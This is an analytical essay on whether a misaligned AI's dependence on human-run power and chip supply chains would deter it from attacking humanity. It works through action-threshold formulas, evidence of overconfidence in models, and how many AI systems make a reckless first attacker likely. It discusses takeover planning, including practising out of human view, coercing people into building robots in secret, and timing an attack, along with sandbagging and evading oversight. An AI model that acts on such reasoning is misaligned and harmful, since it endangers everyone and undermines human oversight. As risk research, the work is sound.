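# Miscalculation by misaligned AI that harms the infrastructure it depends on

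## The argument that an AI would not destroy what keeps it running

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips in data centers that draw electricity from the grid, and people operate and repair nearly all of this equipment. Some researchers worry about *misaligned AI*, meaning an AI system that pursues aims, or behaves in ways, its developers and users did not intend. In the worst case they consider, such a system kills everyone. The *dependence argument* is one reason to doubt that this could happen soon. According to this argument, a misaligned AI will not destroy human civilization while it needs people to keep it running, because an AI that killed or disabled the people who run the grid would also shut itself down.

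The argument is about motive, so it only covers a system that recognizes the danger to itself and acts on that knowledge. Suppose an AI system could disable the control rooms of a country's power plants and had something to gain by doing it. It might not notice that its own data center depends on the same grid, or it might notice and go ahead anyway. Either would be a *miscalculation*, an act that defeats the system's own aims because it misjudged its odds, its needs or the act's effects. The system's mistake would not reduce the harm to people in the blackout.

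### What AI systems need from people

In a 2023 essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future course of AI, Jeffrey Heninger listed the main things an AI needs to keep running. One is electricity, which depends on people to run the power plants and to make replacements for the many grid parts that can break. Another is a supply of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI. Heninger puts their lifespan at about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history. Only a few firms, in different parts of the world, can carry out each step. Engineers pass on much of the know-how through apprenticeship, and rival organizations have found it hard to copy. If that is right, an AI that had read everything written about chipmaking would still lack some of the knowledge needed to do it.

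Some of these needs are more immediate than others. A data center without power stops as soon as its backup supply runs out, whereas a shortage of new chips would take years to have a noticeable effect. People disagree about how long AI systems could keep running without human operators, but nobody in the debate thinks today's systems could do so indefinitely.

In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defined a *self-sufficient AI* population as a set of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. To qualify, the AIs must be able to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Just to stay switched on, they would need swarms of robots to repair the power supply and the buildings. To grow, they would also need to mine high-purity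 quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and build new data centers and power stations. Over a longer period, they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and protect themselves against hazards such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thought it clear that the AIs of the time could not do all this.

Her definition of self-sufficiency depends on what people have actually installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI with every necessary skill would not meet it if humans still built and maintained the power plants by hand. She doubts this gap between capability and deployment would last, because she expects AI companies and chip factories to automate themselves within a couple of years of being able to. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Once one exists,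 the dependence argument would no longer apply.

### Who makes the argument

Heninger was responding to a scenario in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which everybody on Earth falls over dead within the same second. Heninger objected that making the other side lose a conflict is not enough to win it, because both sides can lose. If everyone died tomorrow, the AI would lose the grid, the chip factories and everything else that sustains it. He called killing all humans "suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI, a system powerful enough to remake society).

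Most of the AI Impacts essay deals with ways the AI might get around this. It might work out for itself how to run the supply chain. Heninger grants that it could, but thinks it could not be confident of success without trying, so an AI that attacked before trying would be risking its whole future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human ones would lower the risk but not remove it, because the AI would still have to learn how to do the work. The AI might try to practice first, but Heninger replies that people would notice. It is hard to tell whether a very intelligent system is lying about its aims, but much easier to tell whether it is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid. Finally, the AI might enslave or persuade the people who have the skills until it had learned them. But it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people across the world,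 which looks harder than winning over a chosen few.

The point about practice is the strongest of these replies, because the AI would have to either risk acting without practice or practice where people could see it. But it depends on people continuing to do the work themselves. If Cotra is right that firms will race to automate chip factories because automation is faster and cheaper, an AI would get its practice through ordinary business without alarming anyone.

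In the forum discussion of Lukas Gloor's *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024), one commenter made a broader version of the argument: the first AIs slightly smarter than humans would not pose a catastrophic risk, partly because of "rational self-restraint". The commenter thought such an AI might be able to talk someone into making a deadly virus but would have little reason to. The virus would probably leave survivors, the AI would still need humans to maintain its hardware, and people could shut it down if they caught it, because it would lose any physical contest. The commenter expected at least a few years to pass between these first systems and the mass production of dexterous robots.

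The commenter's argument covers more cases than Heninger's essay. Heninger considered an attack that kills everyone, after which the AI fails because nobody maintains it. The commenter had in mind attacks that leave survivors, who can shut the AI down. They also allowed for one kind of exception, that bugs might cause localized disasters when people put AIs in charge of large projects. This exception is considerable because self-restraint does not prevent bugs.

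*The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on a forum for discussion of AI risk, gave a blunter, popular form of the argument. It described humans and AIs as living in symbiosis, so that AIs that exterminated humanity would be committing "mass suicide". It argued that only suicidal AIs would try this, and that they would have to fight all of humanity and the majority of AIs, which would prefer to go on existing. The post's author added that humans can live without AIs, that superhuman AIs will know this, and that they will "probably be rational agents". Several readers answered that the dependence is temporary. An AI could persuade people to build it robot bodies, use them to maintain itself and build more, and kill everyone once it no longer needed people. The author agreed that AIs will one day stop needing humans, but disagreed about how soon, because he expected robotics to advance slowly, and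 about what the AIs would want by then.

Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world and worries that they might, makes the same claim. She writes that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they wiped out every last person, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us". She finds this useful mainly for forecasting, because people can watch for AI systems taking steps toward self-sufficiency. She does not offer it as reassurance, and she gives two warnings. AIs might become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing some humans into building what they need, perhaps in secret. They might also take over and hold power firmly while still relying on people for physical work. Such an AI would have good reason to keep power-plant workers alive and working, but its dependence on them would not stop it from taking over.

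### The argument as a decision rule

The proponents state the argument in words, but a short calculation makes plain what it needs. Suppose an AI compares two courses, attacking or continuing to cooperate. Let *W* be the value to the AI of attacking and surviving, *L* the value of attacking and failing, and *C* the value of continuing to cooperate. Let *p* be the AI's own estimate of the chance that it would both prevail and survive. The expected value of attacking is then *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*. Attacking looks better than cooperating when this sum is larger than *C*, which, so long as *W* is greater than *L*, happens when

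*p* > *p*\* = (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

The quantity *p*\* is the *action threshold*, the probability of success above which attacking looks better to the system than continuing to cooperate. If an AI values victory at 1, failure at 0 and cooperation at 0.6, its threshold is (0.6 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.6. If it estimates a 50% chance of success, an attack is worth 0.5 to it, so it keeps cooperating. If it estimates 70%, an attack is worth 0.7, so it attacks.

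An AI's dependence on people lowers *p*. To succeed, the AI must defeat humanity and then survive without it, so *p* is the chance that it defeats humanity multiplied by the chance that it survives afterwards if it does. An AI might be 90% sure that it could kill everyone but give itself only a 10% chance of keeping the power on afterwards. Its *p* would then be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, far below the 0.6 needed for the attack to be worth making. With the same 90% chance of killing everyone, it would have to put its chance of surviving alone above two in three to reach that threshold. The example illustrates Heninger's point that both sides can lose.

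The threshold depends on how good a life the AI can expect if it cooperates, and writers disagree sharply about this. Matthew Barnett, a regular participant in online debates about AI risk, thinks violent takeover would probably be irrational even for an AI able to carry it out, because compromise with the rest of the world would be less risky and a more efficient way to get what it wants. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects misaligned AIs to trade and work within existing institutions, which amounts to a high *C*. If *C* is as large as *W*, the threshold reaches 1 and no chance of success is high enough to justify an attempt.

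Salib and Goldstein (2026), in an article for the *Virginia Law Review*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They model humans and AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best for itself by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Under present law, they argue, each side's best strategy is to disempower or destroy the other permanently, even if it suffers heavy losses in doing so. Salib explained part of the reasoning on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research (*Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2025). The law treats an AI system as its developer's property, and the developer values the system more the better aligned it is, so a misaligned system can expect its owner to alter or replace it. In the formula, its *C* is close to its *L*. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs certain legal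 rights, which would work by raising *C*.

This matters for the dependence argument because dependence lowers *p* but does not keep *p*\* high. Suppose the AI that gives itself a 9% chance expects retraining or deletion, so cooperation is worth only 0.05 to it. Its threshold drops to 0.05, and the attack looks worthwhile. An AI with so little to lose would hold back only if it thought survival without people was nearly impossible.

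*C* also includes whatever the AI expects to gain by waiting. An AI that cooperates today can still attack in a later year, when it, or successors with the same aims, can manage alone. If it shares Cotra's forecast and expects to keep its aims until then, waiting is worth a good deal to it. In that case, the dependence argument gives a reason to expect the AI to postpone an attack, but doesn't rule out a later one. The delay would still give people more time to prepare.

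### What has to be true of the AI

A real system may not behave as the formula recommends. The dependence argument covers a period when AI systems are not yet at their most capable, and *The AI apocalypse myth* itself assumes that less intelligent beings are more likely to make poor or irrational decisions. For dependence to protect people during those years, five things have to be true.

1. The AI estimates *p* well. The rule runs on the system's own estimate, so an AI that puts its chance at 70% when the true figure is 9% will attack, and will then most likely perish along with its victims.

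2. The conclusion holds for every dangerous system, and not just for the typical one. If a single system could do the damage alone, the restraint of all the others would not undo it.

3. The AI cares about the distant future. Chips that wear out in six years are a deterrent only to a system for which the sixth year counts, and Heninger accepts that his argument has no force for an AI without long-term goals.

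4. The AI acts consistently on its aims. Salib makes this an explicit premise of his own model, telling AXRP that the AIs in it pursue their goals "in a coherent and rational way".

5. The AI foresees what its actions will do. A system that brings down the grid as a side effect of some other task has never weighed an attack against cooperation, and its threshold, however high, does not come into play.

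## Overestimating its ability to survive without people

The dependence argument first assumes that the AI accurately estimates *p*, its chance of both prevailing and surviving afterwards. If the AI overestimates *p*, it may cross the action threshold, attack, and then fail to keep its own power supply running. An underestimate harms nobody, because the AI passes up an attack that would have worked.

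How likely an AI is to overestimate its ability to survive without people depends on how hard that ability is to estimate and how well AI systems judge what they can do. Researchers have measured the second quite thoroughly, although mostly on programming tasks.

### How hard the estimate is

In one online argument about AI takeover, a participant imagined that all humans died at once, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. Whenever the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself, and the robots can build more robots from salvaged parts. The participant didn't expect anything to break soon, because solar panels can work for 30 years and GPUs might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. The participant also argued that the AI wouldn't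 have to rebuild today's chip industry. It could draw circuits with electron beams, a method that is far too slow for a business but much easier to set up, and make up for the slowness by filling warehouses with millions of machines.

The opponent expected the AI to lose power within two weeks, which would stop every other project. They also thought that AIs that took over without first automating the economy might need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

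Much of this gap came from a misreading. The opponent had thought about the question but had assumed that the AI drew its power from the grid. On learning that the solar panel worked independently, they agreed that the AI could rebuild its supply chains, though painfully and slowly. The first participant mentioned that, in practice, household solar panels in their area shut down when the grid does, although they thought a resourceful engineer could get around this. An AI planning to outlive humanity would have to get many such details right, including some that nobody has thought to check.

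Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, also disagree widely in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee gives self-sufficient AI a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives. Cotra, as before, thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years.

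They also discussed an easier milestone, in which some people remain and an AI directs them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggested that thousands of people working alongside millions of robots might be enough. Lee first said tens of millions of people, and later that he didn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions. He reasoned that the tasks left for people would be spread all over the world. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would still have to be there to do the other 1%.

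Lee and Cotra disagree partly about know-how. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on people who know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AI systems on this knowledge by then, since doing so is profitable, and that capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. An AI would have to try running a factory to find out which of them is right.

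Heninger's point about practice, in his essay for AI Impacts, matters here because people would notice a trial run on that scale. He adds that people might supply the test themselves by asking an AI to show that it can rebuild itself, for instance by designing self-copying spacecraft, a request he considers obviously dangerous. Without such a request, an AI that wants to stay hidden has to rely on an estimate it has never checked against results.

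One reader complained that the essay never considers the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious ways to make it easier. The complaint seems fair, since an AI could run simulations or practice parts of the work in ordinary jobs. But partial tests don't show whether everything would keep working together without human help, and repeated success on the parts could easily make an AI too confident about the whole.

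### How well AI systems predict their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments in which they asked language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to predict whether they would succeed at a task before they had finished it.

The first used 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated the probability that it would solve a task, and separately attempted it. The researchers warned in the prompt that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. Every model, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, overestimated its success rate. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they were more likely to solve.

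In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model could decline any contract. The researchers chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. They told the model whether it had succeeded after each contract it accepted, and instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. At the ninth contract, all the models still predicted a better than 50% chance of success. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth, and made money.

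In the third experiment, the models worked on longer software repairs, with up to 70 steps, and gave a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

The contract experiment also shows what the models did with their estimates. Each model behaved roughly as if it had a cut-off, accepting a contract when its estimated chance of success was above the cut-off and declining when it was below. At the cut-off itself a model should be indifferent. If *w* is the money it has so far and *u*(*w*) is how much it values having that amount, then at a cut-off *q*

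*q* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *q*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

which rearranges to

*q* = (*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)) / (*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w* − 1)).

This is the same action threshold, with a dollar won in place of victory, a dollar lost in place of defeat, and declining in place of cooperation. Barkan and colleagues used the cut-offs to work out each model's *u*, and found that the models' choices were approximately rational given the probabilities they had stated. Their decisions were poor because those probabilities were too high. A system can therefore overestimate its abilities and still act quite consistently on that estimate.

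Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found larger errors on harder work. They gave AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps, 100 software tasks of a kind that typically requires changes to about four files. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

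| Model | Average estimated success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A reviewer that could read the code but not run it made these estimates after the work was done, so they differ somewhat from a system's judgment of its prospects before it acts. The researchers also asked for estimates beforehand. Gemini's averaged 99%, which left almost no room for them to differ between easy and hard tasks. GPT and Claude were also overconfident before the work, but less so than in the later review.

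Asking other AIs for a second opinion would not have helped much. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would pass or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, did help. For GPT, though, this lowered the estimates by about as much for good work as for bad.

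AI systems have improved since then, but their self-assessment has improved less evenly. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents re-created existing programs from scratch and then graded their own work out of 100. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated their work by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. But on one program, the software behind the PHP programming language, both Sol and Opus 5 guessed about 70% when their real scores were 7% and 14.5%. Both recognized that the work had gone badly but greatly underestimated how badly. A system that underrates itself on average can still greatly overrate itself on a critical task.

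*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to putting models in an attacker's position. It gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their work on some cases, but the final score depended on others they never saw. In one task, the agent designs an electric aircraft. It can measure parts, build its own models of the physics and make a few practice flights, but it cannot use the simulator that grades the design by flying it in 34 hidden conditions. One of 112 attempts reached the top score.

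Across the tasks, models scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the ones they could test, and they overestimated their scores on the hidden cases by an average of 21 points. An AI that had rehearsed parts of running a power grid would be in a similar position, except that it would get only one attempt at actually running the grid.

### What an inflated estimate does to the decision

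If the AI from the earlier example, whose action threshold is 0.6, misjudged an attack as badly as Gemini 3 Pro misjudged its code, it would estimate a 0.77 chance of success when the true chance was 0.22. It would attack because it would value the attack at 0.77 and cooperation at only 0.6. On average, such attacks are worth 0.22 to it, so attacking would be a miscalculation even though the AI followed its decision rule correctly. With an accurate estimate, the same rule would have led it to cooperate.

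Overestimating its chance of surviving alone does not always change an AI's decision. Suppose the AI that is 90% sure it could kill everyone really has a 10% chance of surviving afterwards. It attacks only if it puts its chance of surviving above two in three, so it would have to overestimate that chance by about 57 points. The largest gap among the three averages in the table is Gemini's, at 55 points, and the average error in the November engineering tests was 21. If the true chance of surviving is as low as 10%, an AI with ordinary overconfidence still holds back.

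The error needed to make the AI attack shrinks as people automate more of the economy. Once the true chance of survival reaches about 46%, overestimating it by 21 percentage points is enough to make the AI attack, even though it is more likely than not to die as a result. So overconfidence matters most when AI systems can do much, but not all, of the work of keeping themselves running. It makes their dependence on people stop deterring them sooner, perhaps years sooner if automation is slow.

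This calculation uses average errors, and single errors can be much larger. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were each off by more than 55 points on the PHP program. The threshold would also be much lower than 0.6 for an AI that expects to be deleted. Such an AI may attack even if it is only slightly overconfident, or not overconfident at all.

### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

The errors described so far come from estimates that are generally too high. An AI whose estimates were right on average could also overrate the plan it picked.

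Suppose an AI considers 100 plans, each with a true 22% chance of success. It misjudges each plan by a random amount, too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About two-thirds of its estimates then fall between 7% and 37%. The AI, however, is interested in the plan that looks best, and that will be one whose error happened to be large and favorable. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 estimates lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

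22 + 2.5 × 15 ≈ 60%.

The best-looking plan therefore appears to reach the 60% threshold, although its true chance of success is 22%, the same as every other plan's. The best-looking plan would appear to have a 45% chance if the AI compared ten plans, and a 71% chance if it compared a thousand. Comparing more plans makes the AI more confident without making it more likely to succeed.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. The standard remedy is to adjust each estimate toward the typical result for plans of that kind, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. An AI that knew such plans work 22% of the time would lower its estimate for the plan it rated highest most of the way to that figure. But no AI has ever outlived the people who ran it, so there is no record of typical results to adjust toward.

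The example probably exaggerates the effect, because real plans would share some uncertain steps. If all 100 plans need robots to repair the power grid, a mistake about the robots raises or lowers every estimate together, so choosing among the plans adds less error. The shared mistake remains, but it doesn't grow with the number of plans.

The engineering tests show something similar. Cole and colleagues had each model attempt every task eight times. For the seven strongest models, keeping the best attempt at each task raised the average score by about 14 to 18 points. But an agent has to choose by the scores it can see, and choosing that way kept only about half of the gain, because the attempt that looked best during testing was often not the best one.

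*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show the opposite. In the study, five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, predicted how much each of 269 proposed changes would improve or worsen a machine-learning program. The models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the result by two standard deviations of the outcomes on that task, Opus 5.5, the best predictor, predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average. The models' predictions were also no more optimistic for their own ideas than for other models' ideas.

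An agent choosing an experiment has to reason from prediction to result, since it sees the prediction first. When Bansal and colleagues plotted predictions against results, the line for Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61 and an *R*² of 0.49, meaning that predictions and results shared about half of their variation. Dividing *R*² by this slope gives the slope for estimating results from predictions, 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8. Each additional unit of predicted improvement therefore brought only about 0.8 of a unit of actual improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, the same division gives about 0.7. So a model can underestimate the changes that turn out to be large and still overestimate the ones it ranks highest.

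These results are still good evidence that AI systems are not optimistic about everything. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time, and none of the five models showed a general bias toward optimistic predictions. The models were predicting the effect of a specific change to code they were given, which may be easier than predicting whether they can finish a long piece of work.

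### How far these results carry over to an attack

Writing software is very different from taking over the world, and a model that overestimates its code might be more careful about a plan that could end its existence. No experiment has tested this directly, but the available evidence on harder and less familiar tasks is not encouraging. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success at tasks involving typed computer commands, and all three were overconfident. The strongest, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The other two, which are much smaller, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On the harder set, every model lowered its predictions, but by less than its success rate fell.

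If that pattern continues, overconfidence would be worse for a task as hard as surviving alone. But the stronger model made smaller errors, and an AI able to threaten humanity would be stronger than any of these models. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

An AI judging whether it could survive without people would have no past attempts to learn from, which would make its misjudgments worse. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when models had only an abstract description of a test, their predictions of their own behavior had almost no relation to what they did, with a correlation of 0.04. Seeing measurements of their past behavior raised this to 0.19, but a different model reading the same measurements reached 0.28. The models seemed to have no special insight into themselves to add to the measurements, and an AI would have no such measurements for life without people.

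Risk aversion is a stronger reason for doubt. Every model in the contract experiment was risk-averse, meaning it would risk a dollar to win a dollar only at better than even odds. An AI that was equally risk-averse about its survival would have a higher threshold for acting. In the example above, a threshold of 80% would stop an attack that the AI gave a 77% chance of success. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which kept overestimating its chances but made decisions close to those of an accurate system because it was risk-averse.

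But Sonnet became cautious after failing several times in the same conversation, and an AI considering an attack on humanity gets no such practice. Barkan and colleagues also found that most models became less risk-averse, though never risk-seeking, once they had lost more than a couple of dollars. Bets of $1 are weak evidence about a decision with such high stakes. But if the pattern carries over, an AI that thinks it is already losing, perhaps because it expects its developer to retrain it, would be bolder than the average figures suggest.

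The problem may also go away. In the first of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before, although the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy on questions, shows a similar but less steady improvement. The average gap was 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6, where 0 is perfect, but Claude Opus 4.5, which came in between, was slightly worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.1. The trend may not last. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can make calibration worse.

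Developers can also train for calibration directly. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model that played a text game about household chores. At every step the model output a probability that it would finish the chore, and the training rewarded probabilities close to the eventual outcome. Its calibration error, measured in much the same way, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the gain came from better recognition of which chores it would fail at. The model was less able to tell a good attempt at a chore from a bad one.

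This kind of training needs many attempts with known results, which nobody can supply for surviving the end of civilization. Calibration learned on other tasks might carry over, but nobody has shown that it does. Companies have good reason to improve calibration, because a coding agent that can predict its own failures is more valuable to its users. If they succeed, a misaligned AI with accurate estimates would hold back from an attack that would destroy it, as the dependence argument predicts, but it would also be better at recognizing an attack that would work.

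Barkan and colleagues also see a benefit in overconfidence, because they think poor self-knowledge limits several of the dangers from current systems. An AI that deliberately underperforms on a test to hide its abilities has to know which questions it could have answered. If it overrates itself, it will aim for a middling score and get a conspicuously low one. Likewise, an AI that tries to evade oversight needs to know when it will succeed, because a failed attempt can expose it. The researchers warn, though, that calibration could improve rapidly in future models.

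This reassurance works when the AI's mistake shows up early. In the example, though, the formula would give the same 22% chance for two very different AIs. If an AI has a 25% chance of defeating humanity and an 88% chance of surviving if it does, it will usually fail at the first stage, and people will probably catch it. If it has an 88% chance of defeating humanity and a 25% chance of surviving afterwards, it will usually defeat humanity and then die itself.

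AI systems get plenty of feedback on skills that would help with the first stage, such as writing code and finding security flaws. They get much less on the second stage, which is running mines, chip factories and power stations without people. Their estimates of how well they could manage the second stage are therefore likely to be less reliable, and an AI would discover a mistake in them only after it had killed or disabled the people who could have fixed the grid.

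## Many systems, of which the least cautious acts first

The calculations so far concern a single AI deciding whether to attack. But people already run AI systems in very large numbers, and one reckless system might be enough to cause a disaster. The risk then depends on the worst misjudgment likely among them, which depends on how many systems there are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

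### The earliest of 1,000 attackers

The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named the problem after a well-known video from the online game *World of Warcraft*. A team of players plans an attack at length, until one of them, Leeroy, charges in before the others are ready and gets everyone killed. titotal expects that whichever hostile AI most underestimates the preparation it needs will similarly attack first, and will alert people to the rest.

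In the basic simulation, 1,000 hostile AIs secretly plan attacks. Each guesses how many years it must spend gathering resources before an attack would have a good chance of success, say 80%, and attacks when that time is up. The correct answer is 10 years. The guesses are right on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two-thirds of the AIs guess between 8 and 12. Yet the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years, and it didn't come anywhere near 10 in any run.

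These AIs have no bias toward optimism, and about half of them guess too long. The first attack comes early because only the lowest guess decides its date. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the average date of the first attack is

10 − 3.24 × 2 ≈ 3.5 years.

The average is slightly earlier than 3.8 years, the most common result, because occasional very early attacks pull it down. The effect resembles the optimizer's curse, but here each AI has one plan, and the AI that overrates its plan the most acts first.

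The same calculation works for smaller groups:

| Number of hostile AIs | Average date of first attack | Chance that all wait at least 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | practically zero |

titotal also simulated the smaller groups. With ten AIs, the first attack most often came at about 7.5 years, and the attacker had almost never prepared for long enough. With three, the first attack had a fair chance of being on time, which titotal judged about equal to its chance of being four or more years early. A direct calculation is a little kinder to the attackers, since it puts the second chance at only about 1 in 15.

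All these dates depend heavily on how wrong the worst guesses are, and a bell curve makes very wrong guesses rare. titotal points out that people's answers to questions this hard vary much more. If the AIs were typically off by a factor of two, instead of by two years, the lowest of 1,000 guesses would be about one year. If they were typically off by only half a year, the first attack would come at about 8.4 years. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Researchers have also measured overconfidence in current systems, which suggests that the guesses might not be right even on average.

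In another simulation, developers released new models over five years, so the AIs did not all exist at once. The preparation an AI needed fell from 10 years for the first models to 1 year for the last, and the standard deviation of the AIs' estimates of that time fell from 3 years to 1. The weaker systems therefore had a head start and were also the worst at judging their own readiness. Over 10,000 runs, the median date of the first attack was 1.7 years, and the first attacker's median shortfall in preparation was 7.6 years. An AI released at the end of the five years that estimated accurately would not be ready until year 6.

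titotal warns readers not to treat any of these numbers as predictions. But the main result holds for a wide range of numbers: when many AIs could attack and their guesses differ, the first attacker is unlikely to be a typical AI. The same reasoning applies if the AIs are guessing when they could survive without people. If self-sufficiency is really 10 years away, the danger comes from the AI that thinks it is three years away.

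### Rare mistakes in large numbers

A simpler calculation does without the bell curve. Suppose each AI has a probability *e* of misjudging its position badly enough to attack. It avoids the mistake with probability 1 − *e*, and *N* independent AIs all avoid it with probability (1 − *e*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them attacks is therefore

1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

If *e* is 0.001 and there are 1,000 AIs, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 100 AIs it is about 10%, and with 5,000 it is more than 99%. So if a developer runs many such systems, showing that 99.9% of them would never attack gives little assurance that none will.

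Safety researchers already apply this reasoning to everyday use of chatbots. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer will give one a day on average if people ask it a million questions a day.

Real systems also differ in how likely they are to fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few requests most likely to set off bad behavior. Risk could be just as concentrated in a population of AIs. If 999 AIs each had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking and one had a 10% chance, the chance of an attack would be about 10%, nearly all of it from that one system. Researchers who tested 50 of the AIs at random would miss it 95% of the time.

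### A loss that every AI would share

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group can go wrong in this way even when all its members mean well. In the paper's model, each agent can take a step that would affect everybody. Each agent estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent will wrongly act about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.84^4, or about 50%. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

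The *unilateralist's curse* fits the dependence argument better than it fits an ordinary struggle for power, in which the winner gains something that the others do not. As long as every AI depends on people, an attack that ends the power supply is a loss for all the AIs, including the one that carries it out. Even if a thousand AIs all needed the grid to stay up, a misjudgment by one of them could still bring it down.

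Bostrom and colleagues also describe a remedy. A rational agent would realize that its decision matters only if everyone else has decided not to act. In that case, it is the most optimistic member of the group and has probably overestimated the value of acting. It should therefore require a higher estimate before it acts. In one version of their model, an agent should act on any estimate above 0 if it is alone, above 0.54 if it is one of two, and above 1 if it is one of four.

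In the simulation with 1,000 AIs, an equivalent cure would be for every AI to add about 6.5 years to its guess, which would move the average first attack to year 10. But all of them would have to do it. If 990 AIs added the 6.5 years and ten did not, those ten would bring the average first attack forward to about year 6.9. An AI that judges its chances badly also seems unlikely to make this correction well.

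Rivals also give an AI a reason to hurry. titotal notes that a hostile AI cannot wait forever, because people might discover its plans or another AI with different goals might destroy it. In the decision rule, these risks lower *C*, the value of continuing to cooperate, and so lower the threshold for acting. Hostile rivals should make a careful AI trust its own estimate less, but they also make it willing to act at worse odds. Which effect is larger would depend on how much the AI expects to lose by acting too late.

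### Copies that make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the AIs err independently, which is unlikely. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and the copies would tend to make the same mistakes because they all learned from the same data.

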